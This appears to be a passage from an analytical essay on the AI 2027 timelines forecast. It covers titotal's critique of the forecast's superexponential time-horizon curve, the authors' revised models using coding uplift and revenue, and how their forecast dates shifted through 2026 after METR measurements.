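The new model also forecasts a much later date. With every input at Lifland's median, the old first method reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gets there in December 2031. The AI Futures Project explains the five-year difference from the superexponential case, which is the closer comparison because the new model's median inputs are superexponential too:

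| Change from the old model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI assistance speeds up research less before a superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Revised inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in a company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments now limits software progress | 1 year |

titotal's discovery overlaps only with the first row, and only with part of it. Some of those two years come from diminishing returns, the problem that Johnson had helped to correct in May. The rest come from lower research speed-ups on the way to a superhuman coder. The authors attribute half of that reduction to the error in the old formula and half to their having since adopted a less optimistic view of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. They don't convert these shares into months, but the error probably explains less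 than one year of the five, which fits the nine months they had measured separately.

The other three rows reflect the authors' own remodelling, except for about 0.6 years in the second, which comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected. They say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. That is to their credit as modellers, but it also means the 2027 date had depended heavily on choices that seemed reasonable to them in April 2025 but no longer did by December.

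Lifland was glad afterwards to have set a personal median later than either original method gave. Lifland adjusted the new model's result in the same way, moving the median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. On 8 January 2026, eight days after the new model's release, the authors made their first correction, fixing a problem in their comparison with the old model, and the new date for a superhuman coder moved slightly later. They have kept revising the model since, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added evidence from coding uplift and company revenue.

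## The shape of the curve and uncertainty about the model

None of these corrections removed the curve that titotal objected to most. The AI Futures Project kept it in the new model and became more confident in it than in April 2025.

### The equation and its rivals

The original write-up described the curve only in words, which titotal turned into an equation. If the first doubling takes a time T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

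t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2^n, solving for n gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracketed term reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With the forecast's central values of T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever the starting horizon. For later dates, the formula produces complex numbers.

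In the early years, though, the curve is very hard to tell from an ordinary exponential. Starting both at 15 minutes, and leaving out any help from AI, gives these horizons:

| Months after the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

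titotal made the same point with METR's past data, fitting two curves that each had three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shortening of 8.4%. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", has a squared term in the exponent, so its growth keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity. They matched the past about equally well, and both did better than the curves in the AI 2027 model. But by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp a horizon of a few months.

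titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland had set for a superhuman coder:

| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
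| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them and did not think them equally likely. The authors liked this part of the essay and agreed that many lines fit the data. Time has since ruled out the curve with 20% shortening, because in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still waiting even for an automated coder, the weaker milestone.

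### The case for superexponential growth

With so little data, the choice of curve depended on argument. In the April write-up, Lifland and Jurkovic cited as support for superexponential growth that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, about a month later for Grok 3 compared with a rumoured seven for GPT-4. The shorter delay actually weakens the case for superexponential growth, because METR's graph uses release dates. If the delay shrinks, successive models appear closer together in time than they were, and progress looks faster than it was. Lifland credited titotal with convincing the team to drop this argument.

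The December 2025 reply makes a stronger case. It starts from a hypothetical AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. This AI's horizon on METR's scale of human working time would be infinite, because it would not fall short at any task length. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential never does.

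titotal had rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, which, read literally, means a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The April write-up hadn't fully endorsed it either. METR scores AIs on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, so an AI's success rate could go on falling as tasks got longer.

The authors answered with a thought experiment about a human coder sped up 100 times, who can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, which is above the 80% the measure requires. But the argument works only if the coder can tell which attempt succeeded and the chance per attempt stays above about 1.6% however long the task is. The authors weren't sure the chance would stay that high.

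Kokotajlo offered a simpler picture in the comments on the AI Futures Project's December post, in reply to a physicist who found superexponential trends "unphysical". Suppose that a person's performance after working for a time t is h₀ + ht and an AI's is a₀ + at. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but gains less from extra time. The person catches up at

t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

and this is the AI's horizon. As a approaches h, t* goes to infinity, although nothing about the AI itself becomes infinite.

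Titotal replied that people and AIs both get diminishing returns from extra time, and that chess engines beat every grandmaster even though they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Titotal also argued that an AI with a 200-year horizon would already be superhuman, since nobody works that long. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple but said that curved ones led to similar conclusions. He also thought it reasonable to assume exponential growth and a lower requirement for an automated coder.

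Kokotajlo's picture makes an infinite horizon much less strange than titotal suggested, but it doesn't show when growth will start to become faster than exponential, which is what matters for dates in the next few years. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think a gradual change is more likely.

Their other argument is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long project to another. Moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, whereas moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge.

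titotal had already objected to an earlier version of this argument, in which going from a week to a year was about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. The numbers are consistent with 10% shortening, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. But language models learn from examples, and titotal pointed out that examples and tutorials are much more common for short tasks than for year-long ones. The authors' reply has no direct answer to this.

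Lifland did check the formula against his own intuitions, estimating how hard each doubling would be before working out what his estimates implied about the curve. He expected doublings to become substantially easier once tasks took weeks or months, and found the formula too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found nothing better that was equally simple, so he kept this one. That comes close to conceding titotal's objection to this particular curve, but it doesn't weaken the case for some kind of superexponential growth.

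The authors had a better answer to the test with a 15-nanosecond starting horizon. The user who ran it had lowered the horizon but left the first doubling at 4.5 months. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much longer doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going back 36 doublings makes the first one last more than 16 years. This removes the absurd result, though the 10% figure still needs justification.

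The authors concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above the original 45%. They called their earlier thinking underdeveloped and agreed with titotal that the recent acceleration in METR's data was weak evidence, so their added confidence came from the conceptual arguments. In June 2025 Lifland had estimated that without such growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but still above 10%.

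### What the December model did with the uncertainty

In the December model, each doubling takes a median of 0.92 times as much effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, as the one before. Users can set this factor to 1, which makes growth exponential, or higher, which makes it slow down. According to the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo tried the exponential setting with his other inputs unchanged, and the forecast arrival of an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the doubling time also set to its recent value of about four months, the forecast is 2030.

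The choice of curve also affects how much other guesses matter. Lifland's central estimate was that an automated coder needs a horizon of about 125 years, while Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. On the original 4.5-month exponential, raising the requirement from one year to 125 adds 31 months to the forecast. On the original superexponential, it adds only six, because the doublings are so short by then. The authors were very unsure about the required horizon, but that uncertainty matters much less to a forecaster who is sure of the superexponential.

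The forecasters turned down some of titotal's requests for more uncertainty in the model. They saw little to gain from varying the starting horizon, and they kept a single formula for the curve, although Lifland had said that ideally the model would allow for several. titotal also thought the model had too many parameters for so few data points. The forecasters replied that without those parameters they would have to account for the same factors by intuition, which nobody could inspect. They partly agreed that the model's ranges were too narrow, and adjusted their personal forecasts to account for this.

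Besides moving his median later, Lifland moved the date by which he was 90% sure of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. He said he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and worried that METR would stop measuring it by 2027, just when people needed to know whether time horizons were growing toward infinity.

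### Did the exponential hold up?

In a January 2026 comment, titotal judged that METR's exponential had held up and the superexponential had not. GPT-5's result gives this some support. The model, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which implies a doubling time of seven months, counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release.

But January was too early to tell whether growth was exponential or superexponential. Nine months into the forecast, exponential and superexponential curves with the same initial doubling time gave time horizons only five minutes apart, far less than the error in METR's estimates. The evidence counted against the pace the authors had assumed and the much steeper curve they had publicized, but not against superexponential growth in general.

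The next measurements were above METR's original trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and now thought that much too low. Projected from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the horizon for Opus 4.6 would be about five hours with METR's original seven-month doubling time, about nine with its newer estimate of 4.3 months, and nine or ten with AI 2027's superexponential curve.

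The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It just excludes the seven-month trend but includes both the faster exponential and the superexponential. So titotal was right if "METR's exponential" means the faster one, and probably wrong if it means the long-run trend in the essay. METR's tests are unlikely to settle whether the curve is superexponential, because they have too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably.

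Horizons vary widely with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts 50% horizons about 20 times higher on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times lower on typical tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that AI 2027's curve was more than 100 times above the 80% horizons for the companies' own research work. He also calculated that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the curve implied. The gaps were 33 and 41 times when he compared the companies' data with METR-style horizons, but he had inferred those horizons from a general capability score, so the conversion may account for part of the difference. Even so, a forecast that treats METR's horizon as a measure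 of real research work could be badly wrong even if its curve is right.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

The forecasters responded to the new measurements by moving their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The revision did not depend on settling the shape of the curve, but the curve magnifies the effect of a shorter doubling time. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, cutting the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 means the horizon becomes infinite in 50 months instead of 69.

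The August post describes the reliance on time horizons as a source of "huge weaknesses". It was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about superexponential growth, which could lead to vastly different dates. titotal had made the point about the curve fourteen months earlier. The post agrees with that point but doesn't mention titotal where it lists these weaknesses.

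The new method the authors preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Kokotajlo put the present uplift u₀ at 2 and the doubling time D at five months, and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

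This avoids most of the argument about infinite horizons, but its inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. Kokotajlo's date moves to spring 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2, and to autumn 2027 with one of 4.

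The AI Futures Project also added a method based on revenue. They estimated how an AI company's income rises with the capability of its models, then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. However, the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

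The forecasters drew different lessons about uncertainty. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods agreed. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Their medians in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows.

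### The November forecast

Less than three months later, the forecast moved again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

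The biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on a composite of many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their post's summary credits METR's report and does not mention titotal.

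This evidence has little to do with the disputed curve. In their reply to titotal, the AI 2027 authors expected such composite scores, unlike time horizons, to rise steadily with effective compute. A faster rise therefore supports their belief that AI is speeding up research, but not their belief that long tasks get easier and easier to master. titotal had accepted that AI assistance was the most obvious reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but objected to how the model calculated its effect.

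It does support titotal's complaint that the model understated the uncertainty, though in an unexpected direction. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. When the authors kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They acknowledged that this estimate relied on a small and unusual subset of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong, and they listed possible reasons for the error. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

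METR's estimate is uncertain too. The 95% interval for the acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the supporting evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, combined with growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. As with the six curves, more than one model fits the few data points available.

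Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration at Anthropic. He also objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often expect AI to get stuck later, when it needs data from other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about that stage. One of the very few predictions titotal's essay made with confidence was that AI would not set off runaway progress by improving its software alone. If Tadepalli is right about the experiments, the acceleration is only weak evidence against that prediction.
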